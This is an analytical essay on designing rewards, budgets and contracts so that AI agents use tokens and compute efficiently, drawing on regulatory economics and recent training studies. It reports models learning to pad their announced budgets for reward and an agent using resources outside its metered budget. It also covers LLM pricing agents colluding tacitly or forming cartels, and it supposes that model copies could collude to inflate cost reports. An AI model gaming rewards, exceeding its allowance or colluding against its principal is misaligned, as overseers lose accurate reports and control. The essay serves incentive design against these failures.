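The allowed error also grows with the budget. At a tolerance of 0.2, a budget of 1,000 tokens allows an error of 200 in either direction, and a budget of 5,000 allows 1,000. A model that can't predict its length closely can therefore stay within the tolerance more easily by announcing a large budget and writing a longer answer to match. The trained model could do this, since its answers grew longer when Li and colleagues filled in larger budgets themselves. A close match between budget and length may mean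 that the model lengthened its answer to fit the budget, rather than that it forecast the length well.

The model can also pad its budget without writing a longer answer. If the tolerance is 0.5, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.75 with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 1 with a budget of 2,000. Li and colleagues found that, with a loose, fixed tolerance, the model learned to match its budget to the length of its answer and then began inflating the budget to earn a higher reward. This is direct evidence that a language model can learn to pad its budget when training rewards it for doing so.

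A user who knew the tolerance would need more than that to correct for the padding, because the best budget also depends on the model's chance *p* of answering correctly. The expected reward changes with the budget in proportion to (2*p* − 1)cos θ, so the model does best to announce *c*/(1 − *w*) if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and *c*/(1 + *w*) if it is more likely to be wrong. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.2, these budgets are 1,250 and 833 tokens. The reward therefore favors lower budgets on questions the model is likely to get wrong.

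To discourage inflated budgets, Li and colleagues reduced the tolerance steadily during training, from 6 to 0.1. At 0.1, padding the budget by about 11 per cent maximizes the reward for a correct answer. But the tolerance stays above 1 for roughly the first 85 per cent of training, and during that period raising the budget, up to the cap, always increases the reward for a correct answer. The gain is small at first. At a tolerance of 6, doubling an accurate budget raises the reward only from 0.75 to 0.78.

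With a tight, constant tolerance of 0.2, the model used only 1,546 tokens on average on the competition problems and solved 10 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent with the shrinking tolerance.

### Weitzman's formula applied to tokens

The Soviet formula for costs can replace both the tolerance and the cap. The principal gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds

β(*t*₀ − *f*) + α(*f* − *c*) if *c* is at most *f*

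β(*t*₀ − *f*) − γ(*c* − *f*) if *c* is more than *f*,

where *t*₀ is the principal's tentative figure for the task. Suppose *t*₀ is 4,000 tokens, and the rates α, β and γ are 0.035, 0.050 and 0.065 for every thousand tokens. The table compares this reward with the tolerance-based one for a correct answer, using a tolerance of 0.2 and a cap of 4,000.

| Announced budget | Tokens used | Tolerance-based reward | Weitzman's formula |
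|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 1.00 | 1.114 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.75 | 1.050 |
| 3,750 | 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.039 |
| 3,750 | 3,750 | 0.75 | 1.013 |
| 4,000 | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.028 |

A model that needs 3,000 tokens gains 0.25 under the tolerance-based reward by announcing 3,750. Under Weitzman's formula, it loses 0.011 by doing so, and another 0.026 if it then uses the extra 750 tokens. The formula also gives a higher reward for the 1,600-token answer than for the 3,200-token one, while the tolerance-based reward is the same for both.

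If the model assigns equal probability to needing 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, its average reward is 1.040 for announcing 3,000 and 1.035 for announcing either of the others. The difference of 0.005 is tiny compared with the one point for a correct answer, and the model might not learn from it. Multiplying the rates by ten would make the difference ten times larger, but 1,000 tokens would then be worth half as much as a correct answer, and the model might learn to use too few tokens on hard problems.

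The principal also has to decide whether to apply the token terms to wrong answers. If it applies them only to correct answers, tokens wasted on failures don't reduce the model's reward, and the model's best budget is the median length of its successful attempts. If it applies them to every answer, the model can earn 0.2 by announcing a budget of zero and giving up at once, which is more than the 0.1 it would expect from using 4,000 tokens for a 10 per cent chance of success. Giving up is the right decision if the rates reflect the actual value of tokens and correct answers.

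The untrained model's answers could supply the tentative figure. The figure's exact value matters less when training compares several attempts at the same task, because every score includes the same figure and it cancels out.

### Budgets set by the principal

An agent has no forecast to pad if the principal sets the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven rewards for agents that work under such budgets. The agents carried out requests by writing code that operated apps, or followed instructions in a simple grid world. The budgets limited tokens, steps or calls to other software. They varied from task to task, and the agent saw its remaining budget at every turn.

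In the table, *x* is spending divided by the budget, and success is worth 1 point. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, the success rate within budget under each reward fell below the best rate that any reward achieved at the same budget.

| Treatment of spending | Formula | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned charge for any overspending, plus a charge for its size | Success − charge of up to 0.5 − (*x* − 1)/2, with the last term also at most 0.5 | 2.9 |
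| No credit after overspending | Success if *x* ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 3.3 |
| Charge from the first token | Success − *x*/2, with the charge at most 1 | 3.8 |
| Fixed penalty for overspending | Success if *x* ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 6.0 |
| Cut-off at the budget during training | Success before the cut-off | 7.6 |

The fixed penalty generally kept the most runs within budget but led to fewer successes. Withholding credit worked better than cutting runs off, probably because an agent that continues past its budget can learn from what it does there. Most of these comparisons used a single training run for each reward, so small differences may be due to chance.

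Trained agents adapted to their budgets. Under three of the rewards, they made about 1.9 software calls per step when they had only 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. None of the rewards made agents comply with their budgets every time, so Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cut-off when agents are in use.

Most of these rewards give no extra credit for finishing under budget. In terms of the contractor example, the sharing rate is zero up to the budget and very high just above it. The agents generally used more tokens and steps when given larger allowances, so a principal that sets a generous budget should expect the agent to use some of the excess.

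Deducting points from the first token does reward savings, but the deduction per token depends on the budget. An agent that uses a thousand tokens loses 0.125 points if its budget is 4,000 tokens and 0.05 if it is 10,000. An agent that could influence its budget would therefore gain by asking for a larger one. The principal must also meter the agent's resource use for itself, since an agent can use resources outside its metered budget, as one did in an experiment reported in *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026).

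### What a fixed budget does to later performance

Training a model under a fixed budget can change how well it performs when it later has a larger one. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small models on mathematics, cutting off every answer at a fixed length and giving no credit for unfinished ones. They then tested the models on competition problems with higher length limits.

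After training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 percentage points higher than its untrained version at that length. With 64,000 tokens available, it scored 30.2 points lower, and it used only about 5,000 tokens on average while the untrained model used 27,000. All 18 main training runs, across the three models, showed the same reversal.

Part of the gain at the short limit came from the model learning to finish within it. The untrained model reached the limit of 4,000 on every competition problem. On a science test, just making it stop and answer at the limit raised its accuracy by 56 points.

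The trained model's weakness with a large allowance was harder to undo. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made it keep thinking, it did no better on the competition problems. Training on easier problems, which the model could more often finish in time, did less harm. With a limit of 8,000, the model trained on easier problems gained 11.6 points at that length and lost 6.8 at 64,000. The model trained on harder problems gained 41.3 and lost 22.3.

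Shorter answers were sometimes nearly as accurate. On a coding test with 64,000 tokens available, the model trained with a limit of 8,000 used 8,310 tokens on average instead of 38,320, and its accuracy fell by one point.

A principal that looks only at token use could mistake the loss of ability for a saving, just as a regulator could mistake skipped maintenance for efficiency. It therefore has to test the agent with larger budgets too. Varying the budget in training may also help. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained on many budgets generally solved more tasks as their budgets grew, and on one harder set of tasks the larger model kept improving beyond its largest training budget. But these agents did different work from the mathematics models, so their results don't show that varied budgets would have prevented the loss.

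### Incentives in the prompt

A principal that uses somebody else's model usually can't retrain it. The principal could describe a bonus formula in the prompt, but this may not change the model's behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports 240 runs in which two models attempted 60 tasks with checkable results. The wording of the incentive had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost.

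This experiment measured whether the models succeeded, not whether they forecast honestly. A model that already does its best can't try harder for a bonus, but it might still change what it reports. The result therefore doesn't rule out that models would pad their forecasts in response to a formula in the prompt.

Stated budgets also have little effect without training. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained on stated budgets largely ignored them. In the experiments by Lamb and colleagues, the larger model could see its remaining allowance throughout, but before training it solved only 37 per cent of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. Both results suggest that a payment formula is more likely to change a model's behaviour as part of the training reward than in the prompt alone.

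### Buying work from an AI provider

If a company sells a model's work by the token, it gains from long answers and can raise its profit by secretly using a cheaper model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract that instead pays the provider a share of the result's value. The buyer sees the quality of the work, but not which model produced it or how many tokens it took.

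In their model, *x* tokens produce quality

*M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)),

where *M* is the best the model can do and *k* is how quickly it gets there. A provider that receives a share *s* and pays *c* for each token keeps adding tokens until the last one earns only what it costs. This gives a quality of *M*(1 − τ/*s*), where τ = *c*/(*kM*) is the smallest share at which the provider will use any tokens at all. The buyer keeps (1 − *s*) of the value, so with a single model its best share is √τ.

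Suppose the provider can use a cheap model with *M* = 60 and τ = 0.04, or a strong one with *M* = 90 and τ = 0.09.

| Provider's share | Provider's profit, cheap model | Provider's profit, strong model | Value the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.74 | 3.43 | 38.4 |
| 30% | 10.76 | 9.15 | 36.4 |
| 42% | 17.16 | 17.22 | 41.0 |

If the buyer could see which model was running, it would insist on the strong one, pay 30 per cent and keep 44.1. Because it can't see this, a provider offered 30 per cent would use the cheap model. The buyer has to offer about 42 per cent to make the strong model more profitable for the provider. The extra payment is worthwhile here, but if the strong model were only slightly better, the buyer might do best to pay 20 per cent and accept the cheap one.

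Sreenivas and Larson fitted this model to pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning programs, one acting for the buyer and one for the provider, settled on choices close to the predicted ones.

The contract doesn't need a cost forecast, which could be padded. But the buyer must know the costs and abilities of the available models to set the share, and must be able to measure quality. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers buyers for whom careful measurement is expensive. Such a buyer might first run a few quick tests on a piece of software and pay for a full inspection only after certain results.

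Inspecting work can cost as much as the buyer would otherwise gain from it. In one example, the strong model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2, while the cheap model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The buyer can tell which model was used only by paying 1 for an inspection. It must also pay the provider 1, so it gains nothing, even though the work is worth more than it costs to produce.

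Saig and colleagues consider random inspection an unrealistic solution, because the buyer could always do better by inspecting less often and promising more for a pass. If the buyer inspected half of the jobs, paid 2 for each one that passed and paid nothing for the rest, the provider would still expect 1 per job from using the strong model, and the buyer would gain 0.5. If the buyer inspected one job in a hundred and paid 100 for a pass, it would gain 0.99.

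They therefore also study contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the payment. In the example, a buyer that inspected half of the jobs would have to pay 2 for every job that did not fail an inspection. If it paid less, the provider would earn more by using the cheap model and hoping to escape inspection. The payments alone would use up the value of the work, so random inspection no longer helps this buyer, although Saig and colleagues show that it can help in other cases.

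## Comparing an AI agent with its peers

Unlike a water regulator, a developer can have the same agent do the same job several times under identical conditions. The attempts that cost less show how much the others could have saved, so nobody has to forecast the job's cost.

Many developers already train language models by comparing attempts. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers one question several times, and a program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the formula for an answer's *advantage*:

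(its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73. If three are right, each right answer gets only 0.58, because the question was evidently easier. If all four are right, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if one took ten times as many tokens as another.

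### A length penalty without a forecast

A reward for brevity fills that gap. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, compare each answer's length *L* with the group's mean length μ and standard deviation σ:

λ = tanh(−0.5 × (*L* − μ)/σ).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 + 0.3λ. A wrong answer earns 0.1, plus 0.3λ if λ is negative, so it can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. The table applies these rules to four answers with a mean length of 4,000 tokens.

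| Answer | Tokens | λ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.56 | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Correct | 3,000 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Correct | 5,000 | −0.31 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Wrong | 6,000 | −0.56 | −0.07 | −1.70 |

If the question were harder and every answer twice as long, the last three columns would stay the same. The other answers show how much work the question takes, so the model doesn't announce its own budget and can't pad it, as it could in SelfBudgeter.

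The same comparison works for other resources. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained agents to answer questions with few web searches. Part of the reward compares the number of searches in each correct run with the fewest and most used by correct runs in its group. If these are one and five, a correct run with three searches gets half the maximum for this part. On one set of questions, removing this comparison lowered accuracy from 37.5 to 35.9 per cent and correct answers per search from 0.34 to 0.30.

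### How close this comes to Shleifer's rule

Shleifer's regulator leaves a company's own cost out of its baseline. Including it would weaken the company's incentive to save. Jiang and colleagues' formula does include an answer's own length in the mean. With four answers, adding 1,000 tokens to one raises the mean by 250, so that answer's gap from the mean grows by only 750. This makes every answer's gap a quarter smaller than it would be if measured from the mean of the other three, and the developer can offset the difference by replacing 0.5 in the formula with 0.67.

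Dividing by the standard deviation can also make the penalty the same however much longer an answer is. Suppose three correct answers have 3,000 tokens each and a fourth is longer. The standard deviation rises in proportion to the fourth answer's excess length, so that answer loses 0.21 points whether it has 3,001 tokens or 30,000. Under Shleifer's rule, by contrast, a company pays for every extra pound of cost.

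The peers here are answers sampled repeatedly from one model, so they don't have the unobserved differences that trouble regulators, such as one firm having to work on rocky ground. But the answers also share the model's inefficiencies. If the model always uses 1,000 tokens to recheck simple sums, the baseline includes those tokens, and training can remove them only once some answers happen to leave them out.

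As training shortens the answers, the baseline falls too. This does not produce a ratchet effect, because a short answer earns its reward by comparison with its current group, and a lower baseline for later groups does not reduce that reward.

### Correct answers that lose points

A simpler penalty subtracts an amount γ for each token from the reward for a correct answer and gives wrong answers zero. Peng and colleagues show that wrong answers then dilute the length baseline. If a fraction *p* of the answers are correct, with an average length of *M*, a correct answer of length *L* beats the group's mean reward by

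(1 − *p*) − γ(*L* − *pM*).

If half the answers are correct and the correct ones average 3,000 tokens, the formula compares each correct answer with 1,500 tokens, so a correct answer of average length looks twice as long as it should be.

The first term partly offsets this. For a correct answer of average length, the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)(1 − γ*M*), which is positive as long as the length penalty is smaller than the reward for being right. Dilution also leaves the gap between two correct answers unchanged, but it brings correct and wrong answers closer together, which weakens the training signal for correctness.

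A length penalty can cause training to discourage a correct answer that is longer than average. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. The correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and the penalty cuts their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The mean reward across all six answers is then 0.255, so the advantage of the 4,000-token answer falls from 1 to −0.17. Training makes this answer less likely, though it discourages the wrong answers more strongly.

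This can happen only when the group contains another correct answer with a higher reward. A lone correct answer scores above the mean if its reward is above zero. The danger is that the shorter answers were lucky, and that the longer method would have been more reliable on similar questions.

The weight on length can also become much larger than the developer intended. In the earlier four-answer table, the 5,000-token answer has an advantage of 0.27. If the fourth answer had also been correct, that advantage would have fallen to −0.68. The rewards would then differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation would cancel the weight of 0.3, so a weight of 0.03 would have given the same result.

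Peng and colleagues measured the damage in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | School mathematics: accuracy | Tokens | Competition problems: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Plain length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Length compared among correct answers | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

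With the plain penalty, the model used a quarter as many tokens on school mathematics but got more answers wrong than before training.

### Repairs

The last row of the table shows Peng and colleagues' own repair, which compares a correct answer's length only with those of other correct answers and leaves the answer's own length score out of the average. This is close to Shleifer's rule, although an earlier step still uses a mean and standard deviation that include the answer's own length. The repair also multiplies the length term by the fraction of answers that are correct, which reduces the pressure to be brief on hard questions. On school mathematics, the model used 37 per cent fewer tokens than one trained for correctness alone, with almost no loss of accuracy. It gained 1.5 points on the competition test, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain may be chance. A second model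 lost 1.3 points on the same test.

Li, Chen and colleagues also compare correct answers only with each other. They reinforce longer correct answers less strongly but never discourage them. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers to school problems by 77 per cent and lost 1.1 per cent of its performance, while a rival method shortened them by 68 per cent and lost 4.3 per cent.

*SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparison with the whole group but recalculates the weight on length for each question. It uses the largest weight that leaves every correct answer at or above the mean reward. In the six-answer example, the 4,000-token answer would get an advantage of zero. The paper reports answers up to 52.6 per cent shorter, and accuracy on competition problems up to 16.6 per cent higher in relative terms. But when every answer is correct, the weight falls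 to zero, so there is no pressure to be brief on the questions that are easiest for the model, which is where Peng and colleagues apply the most pressure.

Other repairs use the group in different ways. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes a reward that uses the sampled answers to estimate whether longer or shorter reasoning helps on each question. With the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a model's answers to competition problems shrank from 13,213 to 7,923 tokens, and its score rose from 52.4 to 60.1. Ordinary group-relative training raised the score to 57.1, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the repair. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that some of the shortening credited to length rewards may come from the training process or from a tight limit on answer length.

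Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, designed a reward meant to keep a model from trading accuracy for brevity. Its length terms apply only to correct answers and add up to zero within each group, so only better accuracy can raise the group's total reward. They found that the model could still give up accuracy to shorten its reasoning, probably because training responds to differences in reward within the group and ignores the total. A shorter correct answer still earns more than longer correct ones in its group, so training reinforces it even if the habit of answering briefly leads to more mistakes later.

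They therefore penalised length only when every answer in the group was correct, and rewarded longer reasoning otherwise. One version of their model then used 53 per cent fewer reasoning tokens with no loss of accuracy. Another used 62 per cent fewer, but its accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points.

### Whether the peers can collude

Regulated companies that are compared with one another can all look efficient by agreeing to keep costs high. Answers in a training group can't be coordinated this way, because the model writes each one without seeing the others and no answer gets credit for improving another's score. If every answer were 3,000 tokens longer, a penalty based on the gap from the group's mean would not change, and any answer that happened to be shorter than the rest would still be penalized less.

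The situation changes once copies of a model are working and know that the principal compares them. Suppose two copies do similar tasks. Each has a 60 per cent chance of success if it uses 50,000 tokens and a 90 per cent chance if it uses 200,000. A copy earns 1 point for a success. It also loses 0.4 points for every 100,000 tokens it uses more than the other copy, or gains 0.4 points for every 100,000 fewer.

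| Average score of one copy | Other copy uses 50,000 | Other copy uses 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Uses 200,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each copy scores higher by using 50,000 tokens than 200,000, whatever the other copy does, so a training update would push the model toward using 50,000. But both copies score higher if both use 200,000 than if both use 50,000. If every 100,000 tokens lower the principal's payoff by 0.4 points, the extra tokens lower it by 0.6 points per copy, while each copy gains 0.3.

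Two copies could reach that outcome by talking, or by watching each other over many tasks and punishing any copy that economised. They might not even need to communicate, because each could reason that another copy with the same instructions will probably make the same choice, and so choose 200,000 expecting the other to do the same.

A supervising program may not notice when a sub-agent inflates its reported cost. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that each sub-agent works from text and reasoning that its supervisor does not see. This private information makes an inflated cost hard to challenge. The paper offers an argument but no experiments.

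### Language models that keep prices high

The closest experiments are about prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning programs set prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs responded to a price cut by charging low prices for a period, then gradually returning to high ones.

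Language models do something similar with no special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, and total profits came close to a monopoly's under one. The other prompt, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices.

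Fish and colleagues then rewound the runs to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, so the agents' notes about avoiding price wars probably help keep prices up. The main result also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Replications show that the results depend heavily on the model and the setting. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the first prompt but only 29 per cent with the second. A warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but did not end it. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them further.

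Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the conditions one at a time, using DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that value future profits | 22% |
| Two that care only about current profits | about 0% |
| One of each | 10% |
| Two, one of which sees less of its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three that value future profits | 36% |
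| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

These results suggest that a principal can make collusion harder by comparing more copies, hiding each copy's results from the others and giving them no stake in later comparisons. The principal should also prevent the copies from communicating privately. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat to form cartels and set price floors without being told to.

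Collusion over cost reports could be easier to sustain than collusion over prices. Sellers that break a price agreement win customers, so they are always tempted to cheat. Suppose instead that a principal pays each of two copies of an AI agent whatever cost the other reports. If the work costs 100 and both report 120, each gains 20. A copy that honestly reports 100 still receives 120, so it gains nothing by breaking the agreement.

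However, a model that will overcharge customers may still refuse to misstate a cost, because setting a high price doesn't require lying. A principal can also count the tokens itself, so the copies would have to waste tokens to raise the baseline. The pricing experiments didn't test whether models make false reports, or how copies behave when they know they face copies of themselves. Fish and colleagues didn't tell their agents that the rival was a computer.

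### Peers built on different models

Using different models might solve two problems, since they are less likely to share the same wasteful habits or the same plan. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether they share a plan in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers at its lowest reasoning setting. Each market ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated it 20 times.

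When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72 per cent and DeepSeek 24 per cent. GPT captured none, because its prices usually drifted so high that customers left. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than same-model markets. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers together captured 92 per cent, more than four sellers of either model. Markets with one seller from each provider captured 2 per cent, but this was not significantly different from the same-model average after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

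A principal should therefore test any mixture of models before relying on it. Keppo and colleagues also found that pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly weakened collusion, because the large one led and the smaller one followed.

Mixing models also brings back Shleifer's problem of comparing companies that differ. Lee's figures show that the output of different models can vary greatly, even when the models do the same task with similar settings.

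| Model | Output tokens per call | Cost of output per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 73 | 2.9 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85 | 12.8 cents |
| DeepSeek Flash | 88 | 10.6 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 112 | 56.0 cents |

Claude uses about one and a half times as many tokens as GPT, but its output costs 19 times as much. A comparison in tokens would make the two look fairly similar. Token counts are also hard to compare because developers split text into tokens differently. Reasoning settings differ too, since Lee could switch reasoning off for Claude and DeepSeek but only reduce it to a minimum for Gemini and GPT. Because a low cost is no advantage if the run fails, the principal also has to compare runs that meet the same standard of quality.

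The principal can adjust by using the peers only to judge how hard the task is. Suppose that on a fixed set of test tasks, agents using model A spend 20 cents on average and an agent using model B spends 50. On a new task, the A agents spend 30 cents, which is 50% more than their average. The principal can then set the B agent's baseline at 75 cents, 50% more than its own average.

This works only if B cannot influence its own average, because otherwise the ratchet effect returns. If an outside provider chooses the model, the adjustment rewards it for choosing a more expensive one by raising its baseline, just as burying cables raised the electricity company's. In that case, the principal should compare what providers charge for work of the same quality, without adjusting for the model used.
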